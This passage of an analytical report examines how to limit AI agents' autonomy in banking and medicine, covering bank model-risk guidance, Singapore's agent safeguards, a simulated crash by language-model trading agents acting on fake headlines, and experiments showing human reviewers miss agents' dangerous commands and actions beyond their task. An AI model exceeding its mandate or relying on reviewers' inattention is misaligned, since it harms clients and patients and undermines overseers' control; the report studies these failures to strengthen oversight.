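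The router had traded correctly for years, but that record was evidence about a program the eighth server was, in effect, no longer running. A working exposure limit would have helped even if nobody knew about Power Peg. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had never connected it to software that could stop the router. If the positions grew steadily, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight's monitoring tool relied on people to notice the problem, and they couldn't have reacted that fast. The SEC fined the firm $12 million in its first case under the market access rule.

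### How banks grade their models

Order checks don't help much with a model that estimates how likely borrowers are to default, since its mistakes may take years to cause losses. Banks use *model risk management* for these models, grading each one by how much depends on it and testing the important ones more heavily.

For 15 years, American banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance ties scrutiny of a model to its *materiality*, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much of the bank's business depends on the model's output, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models that serve regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally count as riskier.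 A model that chooses which customers receive a leaflet might be immaterial, in which case the bank may only need to list it and watch for changes. One that sets the terms of $10 billion in mortgages would need rigorous testing.

A good record doesn't reduce a model's materiality, but it counts when the bank validates the model, normally before first use. Validators examine whether the design and data make sense and compare the model's outputs with what happened. Suppose a model predicts that 2 percent of 10,000 borrowers, or 200 people, will default within a year. If defaults were independent, chance would seldom produce more than about 230. A total of 260 would suggest that the bank should adjust or rebuild the model, unless a recession explains the excess. The bank keeps monitoring the model after approval because products, customers and markets change.

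The guidance warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds risk, and recommends more analysis and a review of the controls before a bank extends a model to a new use. If a bank urgently needs a model that it hasn't finished validating, it can make up for the missing evidence by monitoring the model more closely or by limiting its use, much as banks use limits in trading.

SR 26-2 is looser than SR 11-7, the guidance it replaced. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 lets the timing vary with the model. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

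### Agents outside the guidance

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank therefore has detailed federal guidance for a statistical model that estimates default rates, but for an agent that moves clients' money, the footnote refers the bank to its own risk management and governance. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out the hardest questions themselves.

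The exclusion is defensible. SR 26-2 defines a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates, and a bank can later compare those estimates with actual results. An agent that reads an email, looks up an account and makes a payment produces a series of actions, and its supplier may replace the underlying model every few months. Guidance that extended the old methods to agents could have given banks false confidence. But the agencies postponed the problem without setting any interim limit on what an agent may do.

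The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in its bulletin on the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future". The request is supposed to cover model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. As of early December 2026, it does not seem to have appeared, so its questions are still unknown.

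By June, regulators had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations, according to a Reuters report relayed in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. That same month, a group of attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies' exclusion, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

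On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners that mainly concerns generative and agentic systems. It calls them "super intelligence", a recent executive order's term for what the law had called artificial intelligence. The framework suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, and that the most consequential uses may need tighter restrictions on autonomy. Technical sophistication matters less than these consequences. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

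Its risk tiers can also depend on how much human oversight a system has, so adding an approver might lower an agent's tier, as with the controllability rating for cars. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors a bank may consider, including whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions and how many permissions it has. The firm also notes that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. That is sensible, since a system can have an excellent average before a Knight-style failure. But the framework creates no requirements for banks, so it doesn't cap any agent's autonomy.

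### Singapore's guidelines

The AI guidelines from Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), expressly cover generative AI and AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). They take effect a year later, and firms may phase them in.

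The guidelines set out what MAS expects of firms but let each firm fit its controls to its own risks. Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* describes the earlier draft, which required human oversight, testing, monitoring and change management to be proportionate to the assessed risk of the use. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that under the final version, firms are accountable for third-party systems in the services they deliver. A wealth adviser in Singapore would therefore answer for the office agent's transfers even though another company runs the agent.

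MAS has also worked with banks and technology firms on a design closer to the checks used in trading. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), in which software checks and records each action an agent proposes before it takes effect. The action must fit the agent's mandate and risk limits. Firms have tried SAFR in payments, wealth management and compliance reviews. It is voluntary, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says it is neither regulatory guidance nor a sign of future rules.

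Such checks work only if the agent has to go through them. In November the head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, warned consumers not to give AI agents the login details of their financial accounts (Goh, 2026, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). An agent that logs in as the customer can do whatever the customer can, and the bank may not know it is dealing with an agent. MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol to help banks check an agent's identity and authority.

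In *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (Tan, 2026), Chia's predecessor asks why anyone would give an agent "looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager". Banks limit how much even their best traders can risk, so it would be odd to exempt software because it had done well. An agent may even need a lower limit than a person, since it can trade faster and a thousand copies can make the same mistake.

### Trading agents in a simulated crash

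Many trading agents have no such limits. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 15 published academic designs that use language models. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model, and the most widely used design took more than four minutes to reach a decision. Code was public for seven of the designs, and none of those enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. These are research prototypes that can't place real orders until somebody connects them to a broker, but developers copy them.

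The researchers then tested how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash would trade. They showed each model 108 market situations, three times each, in which it held 300 shares of a large company. Half the situations included an unsourced headline saying that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77 percent of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares. Luna never traded without the headline, so its record over a quiet year would look clean and would not show how it reacts to fake news.

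Old hoaxes turned out to be an unreliable test, because a model may pass only by remembering them. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report an attack that had injured Barack Obama. Given the original wording, Gemini sold in 28 percent of cases and recognised the hoax in most of the others. When the researchers replaced Obama's name with "the President", it sold in 96 percent.

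Wang and Saxena tested what many such agents would do together by simulating an hour of trading in one stock worth $100. Some traders bought when the price fell below that value and sold when it rose above it. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, following the choices the researchers had measured. The fake headline caused a flash crash, defined as a fall of at least 5 percent, in 2 percent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92 percent with 200, and every run with 300 or more.

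The researchers tried three controls. An *automatic freeze* stops new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without input from the model. *Hard limits* cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3 percent of a full position. A *source check* lets the agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The table shows the average deepest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents. The second column shows the results when someone sells a large block of shares over ten minutes, and the third shows the results after a shock like the "flash crash" of 2010.

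| Controls | Fake headline | Large sale | 2010-style crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Source check only | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The hard limits worked because they halted the agents. A stop-loss instead sells the position once the loss reaches 3 percent. When the researchers used one, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past their own limits, so they sold too. A rule that protects one investor can be dangerous when everyone uses it. DeepSeek agents also deepened the 2010-style crash, to 35.9 percent, when they made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes.

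The freeze sometimes stops trading when nothing is wrong. In a calm hour, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. These unneeded halts seem worth accepting to avoid a crash, and a broker could reduce them by making the freeze less sensitive.

The simulation is good evidence that these controls can work, but weaker evidence about how often real markets would crash, because it has only one stock and its agents all decide on the same four-minute cycle. When the researchers gave each agent its own cycle of one to ten minutes, the market crashed after the headline in only 13 percent of runs with 400 agents, but still crashed in 97 percent of runs with 600.

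There is less evidence on payment agents. The tests of *AGENTCAP* covered attacks on agents, not ordinary payment mistakes. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes how digital wallets could hold an agent to a mandate and record what it did, but the argument is conceptual. Gong mainly argues that limits are valuable because they let people safely delegate more tasks. For example, a wallet that holds $50 could let an agent with no track record buy data by itself.

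### Losses that the limit doesn't count

An exposure limit usually covers the setting firm's own losses. If a bank's model rejects a creditworthy applicant, the bank loses only the profit it would have made on the loan. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 2,000 of 100,000 applicants a year, and most of those 2,000 belong to one ethnic group. These rejections would not trigger any loss limit, and the bank's losses on bad loans might even fall.

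Comparing predictions with results doesn't reveal the problem either, because the bank never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Model risk management may also give the bank too little reason to look for it. SR 11-7 defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences", but SR 26-2 narrows this to adverse financial consequences. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time. American lenders must still obey anti-discrimination law and tell rejected applicants why, and the EU's AI Act lists credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. To find unfair decisions, a lender has to compare how its model treats similar applicants from different groups. It could then apply a risk threshold to the difference, which a cap on losses doesn't limit.

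Bad advice can also cause harm without exceeding any limit. The bank's $20,000 daily cap applies to transfers that the office agent makes. If the agent instead persuades 500 clients to move $15,000 each into an unsuitable fund, the clients put $7.5 million at risk without the agent making any transfers. The harm may also build up too slowly for a daily limit to catch. A client with $200,000 in a fund that grows by 5 percent a year would have about $92,000 less after 20 years if higher fees cut that growth to 4 percent. The adviser would need to check whether the advice suits each client, much as a physician checks whether a drug still suits a patient.

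The last gap is between firms. In the simulated crash, each investor held only $30,000 of shares, an amount no broker would consider dangerous. Together, 400 of them held $12 million, and the market could absorb the sale of that much over ten minutes but not within one four-minute cycle. Real markets are often much deeper, but the number of agents is also growing. Wang and Saxena estimate that 1,500 agents could crash a market five times as deep as theirs. That is about 1 percent of the agentic trading accounts the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, though all 1,500 agents would have to trade the same stock on one model's decisions.

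SR 26-2 asks banks to consider what happens when several models share data or assumptions and fail together, but a bank can examine only its own models. The exchanges' existing safeguard isn't enough either. US exchanges pause trading in a large stock if its price moves too far from its average over the previous five minutes. In the simulation, the fake headline never triggered this pause in 300 runs, because the agents sold over four minutes and the average fell along with the price. Regulators seem to be aware of the danger. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that banking supervisors were doing more to contain AI risks. A regulator could require every trading agent to have an automatic freeze, as the simulated agents did, because if only the careful firms installed one, the other firms'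 agents would keep selling.

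## Whether human review gives the protection it promises

The automatic freeze in the trading simulation worked without anyone paying attention. The clinic's rule that a clinician must approve every renewal protects patients only if the clinician notices the wrong ones. Many organisations depend on people in this way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 74 percent of 86 agent systems in use relied mainly on human evaluation. The clinic's threshold for ending prior review assumed that reviewers catch 80 percent of harmful errors, but in recent experiments people often caught far fewer.

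### Why a good record weakens review

People who check a machine's work may show *automation bias*, accepting its output even when it is wrong, or *complacency*, checking less as failures become rare. A clinician shows automation bias if she approves a renewal because the agent reported normal kidney tests, even though the lab report beside it shows otherwise. If she stops opening lab reports after six months without a problem, she has become complacent. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey traced both failures to the way people divide limited attention.

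The classic account of the problem is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants where computers had taken control from operators. The operators now had to watch the computer and step in if it failed, and she argued that automation had left them badly placed to do either.

Monitoring an automated system is hard because even a motivated person can't watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, operators also can't check its decisions as it makes them. They can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable, even though the plant installed the computer because it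 did the job better than them. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice, and operators usually have to step in when something unusual has gone wrong.

The clinic's reviewers have an easier job in one respect, because a renewal can wait while they think. But they see very few errors. If a clinician reviews 200 renewals a day and the agent makes a harmful error in 1 of every 100, she sees two a day. At the clinic's threshold of 1.25 in 100,000, she would see one every 400 working days. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In one of its experiments, individuals missed more than half of the targets when a tenth of the images contained one, a rate thousands of times higher than the clinic's error rate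 would be.

Requiring human review before an agent acts can therefore become a weaker limit on its autonomy as the agent improves, even if nobody changes the rule, because reviewers who see a long clean record learn to stop checking. This is a problem for anyone who wants the limit to hold whatever the agent's record.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Several experiments have measured automation bias by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent for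 diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. These averages include the three cases with sound advice, so the drop in the three cases with errors was probably about twice as large.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone. The doctors then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent over 736 decisions. In 48 of those decisions, the doctor had been right and the system was wrong, and doctors kept their correct answer in 31 of the 48.

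Doctors were much more likely to abandon a correct answer when they thought a cited source supported the system's wrong one. They kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. The doctors judged the sources themselves, so some may have rated a source generously because the answer had already half convinced them. Still, the result suggests that an agent that attaches a guideline to each of the clinic's renewals might make its mistakes harder to catch. Explanations don't reliably help either. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection.

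*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment with mammograms that came closer to the situation of a reviewer who knows an agent's good record. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists ten correct suggestions from a supposed AI system to build their confidence in it, then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the drop in accuracy.

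A clinic needs to know what share of the AI's wrong outputs get past the reviewer, but some of the more reassuring results are percentages of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, doctors lost accuracy after seeing the AI's answer in only 0.6 percent of 5,264 observations. But the AI was wrong in just 120 of them, and 12 met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. That is a tenth of the AI's errors, which is still a good result. The 7 percent rate of overturned correct judgements in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, is also a percentage of all assessments.

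Doctors can also trust AI too little. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a study of 227 radiologists found that AI assistance did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave its output too little weight. A reviewer who wrongly rejects prescription renewals does less obvious harm than one who wrongly approves them, but some patients will go without their tablets.

### Doctors with AI and AI alone

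If a doctor reviewing an AI system's answers reliably caught its mistakes, the two together should do better than the system alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were mostly in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI at the task, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

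*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial with 50 doctors, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. The model alone did better than the doctors using it, possibly because they didn't know how to use it well.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested that explanation by designing a version of the AI that compared its assessment with the doctor's and pointed out where they disagreed. In this randomised trial of 70 doctors, those using ordinary references scored 75 percent. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent, and those who gave their own first scored 82 percent. The AI alone scored 87 or 90 percent (the paper gives both figures), which was not significantly different from either group that used it.

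Later reviews of the evidence are somewhat more favorable to human-AI teams. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in which doctors using a language model did better on average than doctors without one on several diagnostic measures, though the underlying studies had a substantial risk of bias. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that Liu and colleagues pooled 52 healthcare studies and also found that AI generally helped clinicians. However, teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

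There is good evidence that AI can help doctors, but much less evidence that doctors improve on a strong AI system's answers. The trials by Goh and Everett used written cases with the relevant facts already gathered. In practice, a clinician who knows that a patient has stopped eating could correct a renewal that looks fine on paper. Average scores also don't show how many dangerous mistakes a reviewer caught. Still, a clinic can't assume that having a doctor review the agent's work makes the result safer than the agent's work alone.

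### People who approve agents' actions

Four experiments from 2026 come closer to testing human review of an agent's actions before it takes them. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it measured.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one, an agent asked to send a file to an approved auditor. The user had said to send only totals, but the agent had built the file from raw invoices. Some volunteers saw an ordinary request that described only the next step, while others saw a summary that connected that step to the agent's earlier actions.

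In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people with no software background supervise an assistant through 18 simulated actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers work with a coding agent that sometimes produced defects the automatic tests didn't reveal.

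| Experiment | Reviewers | What they had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 testers | One dangerous command | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary request | 20 volunteers | Actions against the user's instructions | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, summary of consequences | 20 volunteers | Actions against the user's instructions | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 members of the public | Actions beyond the task | 59.6% |
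| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Hidden defects in code | 39.4% |

All of these rates are below the 80 percent that the clinic assumed. None of the reviewers was a clinician responsible for a real patient, and people with nothing at stake may be less careful. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly, because it was replacing manual approval with an automated check. In Yan's experiment, some of the actions that went beyond the task were fairly harmless. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

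Other features of the experiments probably made review look better than it would be in practice. Half of the requests that Hossain's volunteers saw were bad, which gave them a reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. A clinician with 200 renewals to approve in a day would review most of them after that point.

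A clinic also cannot find out how well review is working by asking its reviewers. In 34 of the 43 cases where programmers missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a clearer display of an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

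### Skills that fade

Reviewers need to be able to do the work they are checking. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. If routine use of AI erodes a clinician's skill, her reviews will get worse even if she stays attentive.

The best-known evidence of this comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors there had performed without AI before and after its introduction. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The comparison was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the difference.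 According to The Hospitalist, the researchers were surprised that the fall was larger in centres that started with higher rates. They took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected, but unusually high rates also tend to fall by chance.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" in the same way when people review AI agents. For agents, this is still mostly an inference from other kinds of automation. Bainbridge raised a longer-term worry, that automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. The clinic could face the same problem, because its current doctors learned to judge renewals by writing them, while their successors may only have approved an agent's drafts.

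### What a low catch rate does to the threshold

Review is harder to justify when reviewers catch fewer errors. In the clinic's break-even formula, *c*/(*dL*), lowering the catch rate *d* from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the prescription threshold fourfold, to 5 in 100,000. At the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the threshold would be about 7.4 in 100,000.

A higher threshold also seems to shorten the test that the agent has to pass. By the rule of three, 5 in 100,000 takes 60,000 clean renewals instead of 240,000, which at 200 a day is ten months instead of more than three years. But this saving disappears if the clinic learns about errors only from its reviewers. They notice harmful errors at a rate of *d* × *p*, where *p* is the agent's true rate, so *n* renewals in which they notice none show only that *p* is probably below 3/(*dn*). Setting that bound equal to the threshold gives

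3/(*dn*) = *c*/(*dL*), so *n* = 3*L*/*c*

If a review costs $10 and a loss is $1 million, the clinic needs 300,000 renewals whether its reviewers are good or bad, because the catch rate cancels out. If its reviewers caught a fifth of harmful errors and it stopped after 60,000 renewals because the threshold had risen, the agent's true rate of harmful errors could still be as high as 25 in 100,000.

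Weak review also makes it riskier to use the agent at all. Suppose a regulator allows no more than 1 renewal in 100,000 to harm a patient after review. The agent may then make up to 5 harmful errors per 100,000 renewals if reviewers catch 80 percent of them, but only 1.25 if they catch 20 percent.

### Ways to strengthen review

The clinic first needs to know its own catch rate, which it can measure directly by planting errors, as Weber and Taneja recommend. Suppose it adds two false renewals a day, which its software removes before they reach the pharmacy. After 50 days it has 100 results, and if clinicians caught 80, the true rate is probably between about 71 and 87 percent. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, however, because clinicians who spot every tenfold overdose may still miss an interaction between two drugs.

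Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, but there is little evidence for this. Programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues found 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the effect of a warning seems to wear off quickly, so occasional planted errors may not be enough. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. The clinic could reduce that risk by telling clinicians that it plants errors and identifying each one afterwards.

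People who review fewer cases could give each one more attention. Anthropic's users approve 97 percent of requests for single actions but reject 39 percent of its agent's plans. Some rejections must be matters of taste, but people seem to read the plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes more sense if they look harder at a few important changes than at many routine ones.

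Fewer requests don't guarantee better decisions. Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules in advance for things like spending money and deleting files. They mostly chose to have the assistant ask them, and received 11 requests on average instead of 18. Yet they approved 67 percent of the actions outside the task that they were asked about, compared with 40 percent among people who had to approve everything. Yan did not assign everyone in this group at random, but the group's approval rate was higher for all seven actions.

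Selection also depends on how well the system identifies its likely errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39 percent of one system's work and 30 percent of the other's. Even when a system correctly identifies its doubtful cases, showing reviewers its answers can weaken the review. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's top two answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. This helped significantly only when the model was right, and people adopted its wrong answers more often than not. The clinic could hide the agent's recommendation until the clinician has recorded her own, though Everett and colleagues found no overall benefit from having doctors go first.

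The safeguard with the best evidence so far is a second automated system. Anthropic's check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that its testers saw, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. The testers caught only 6 commands that the check missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the total from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. If the testers had been as good on the check's misses as on other commands, they would have caught about 16. After improvements, the check still missed 7 percent of the attacks that Apollo Research, an outside firm, designed to find its weaknesses. The check looks for dangerous commands, and nobody has shown that a similar one would detect that a blood thinner no longer suits a patient.

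*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that gave 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three AI models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The trial tested both additions together, so it can't show how much the ratings alone contributed. The design's advantage for the clinic is that it directs a clinician's attention to particular renewals without making the decision for her.

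Time and authority matter as well, but few experiments have tested them. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it, partly because fixing a defect takes time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often automation bias occurred but made the resulting errors larger. Hossain's volunteers took a median of 33 seconds with the summary of consequences and 16 with the ordinary request. With the summary, they also approved fewer legitimate requests, 86 percent instead of 92. At those rates, the summary would add almost an hour to the clinic's daily reviews and delay about 12 more good renewals. The extra time and delays may be worthwhile, and a clinic that discourages them by setting its clinicians a daily quota or questioning every refusal will catch a smaller share of bad renewals.

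Mitchell and colleagues also propose deliberate pauses, rotating reviewers and regular practice without AI. These measures fit what researchers know about attention and skill, but there is little direct evidence that they work for people who supervise agents. Practice is probably the easiest to defend. If clinicians wrote the renewals themselves one day a month, they would keep some of their skill, and the clinic could compare their decisions with the agent's.

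Some people would keep human approval even if it caught almost nothing, because somebody should be answerable for a decision that can injure a patient. Bainbridge noted that the public may refuse to accept high-risk systems with no human involved. These are reasons to name a responsible person, but not to make her approve 200 renewals a day. If she would miss four in five harmful errors, holding her liable for them punishes her for a flaw in how the clinic designed her job. It would be fairer to hold responsible whoever decides which drugs the agent may renew, sees the results of the planted errors and has the power to stop the agent. A clinic that keeps the signature anyway should leave it out of its estimate of how many errors review will catch, unless it has measured the effect.

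## Whether any control should be beyond the reach of a good record

Suppose the clinic's agent renews 240,000 prescriptions without harming anyone, and the clinic confirms this by following up with patients instead of relying on its reviewers. By its own formula, the clinic should then end prior review. If prior review were a permanent control, meaning one that no record can lift, a clinician would still approve every renewal.

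### The Singapore Consensus and the case against full autonomy

In a report on agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus, a shared list of priorities for AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) argue that agents now take too many steps for people to approve each one. People should therefore decide only at certain points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Developers can relax an agent's approval requirements once it proves reliable. The report advises them to use performance data for this "rather than setting autonomy levels statically", which counts against any cap that a good record can't lift.

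Another principle in the report requires that people can pause, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point and that the agent can't tamper with the controls. It makes no exception for reliable agents, so these controls stay in place even when approval requirements are relaxed. Bengio and colleagues also mention that OpenAI's Operator agent refuses some high-risk tasks outright, but they don't discuss whether a good record should change that. Their evidence is mostly a survey of what companies and regulators already do. It shows wide support for relaxing approval in steps, but not that doing so is safe in medicine or finance.

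Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue for a limit that would apply however good an agent's record was. They sort agents into five levels. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the highest, full autonomy, the agent can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". They examine how the benefits and risks for 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency, change as people give up control. Some benefits grow, especially convenience, but so do the risks to privacy, safety and security. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders, but a fully autonomous agent could create security holes that nobody foresaw.

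Mitchell and colleagues also answer people who want full autonomy. Some hope that it would make up for human error, or that artificial general intelligence, which they expect to be fully autonomous, would help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over a general intelligence. This mostly restates their conclusion, because the objection is that some benefits may depend on giving up control. Their analysis gives good reason to think that risk rises with autonomy, but it can't show how fast, because it draws on product descriptions and earlier research and does not measure how often agents cause harm.

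A ban on full autonomy wouldn't settle the clinic's question either. An agent that chooses among tools the clinic gave it is below the top level of autonomy, even if nobody reviews its renewals. So is a programming agent that writes and runs code, if it can't get outside a restricted environment. In practice, the ban requires a limit that the agent can't raise, which fits well with the Singapore principles. The two documents leave open whether some decisions should always need a person's approval.

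### Which premises could expire

Five arguments support permanent controls. Two combine a judgement about what matters with a factual claim that later evidence could disprove, and the other three rest on only one of these.

| Argument | Premise that evidence could overturn | Premise that it couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm | No feasible record can show that the error rate is low enough | Some losses are unacceptable unless the risk is tiny |
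| Copied mistakes | Copies fail together, and other safeguards can't contain the damage | None |
| Responsibility | Only prior review makes somebody answerable | Somebody must be answerable for a grave decision |
| Entitlement | None | The people affected are owed a human decision |
| Pressure | Fixed rules resist pressure better than flexible ones | None |

The pressure argument is unusual because its factual premise is about companies and governments. Even a perfect record by an AI system would not make that premise less likely to be true.

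### Losses too large for any record

The argument from irreversible harm has three premises:

1. A wrong decision could cause an enormous loss or one that nobody can reverse.
2. The larger the loss, the lower the error rate must be before a system may act without approval.
3. Nobody can collect enough cases to show that the rate is that low.

The conclusion is that no record should end prior review. Butler and Finelli defended the third premise for flight software, though they were writing about the limits of testing, not human approval.

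The clinic's formulas show which decisions the argument covers. By the rule of three, *n* clean cases are enough only if 3/*n* is no higher than the threshold *c*/(*dL*). Rearranging gives the largest loss that a clean record can justify risking:

*L* = *cn*/(3*d*)

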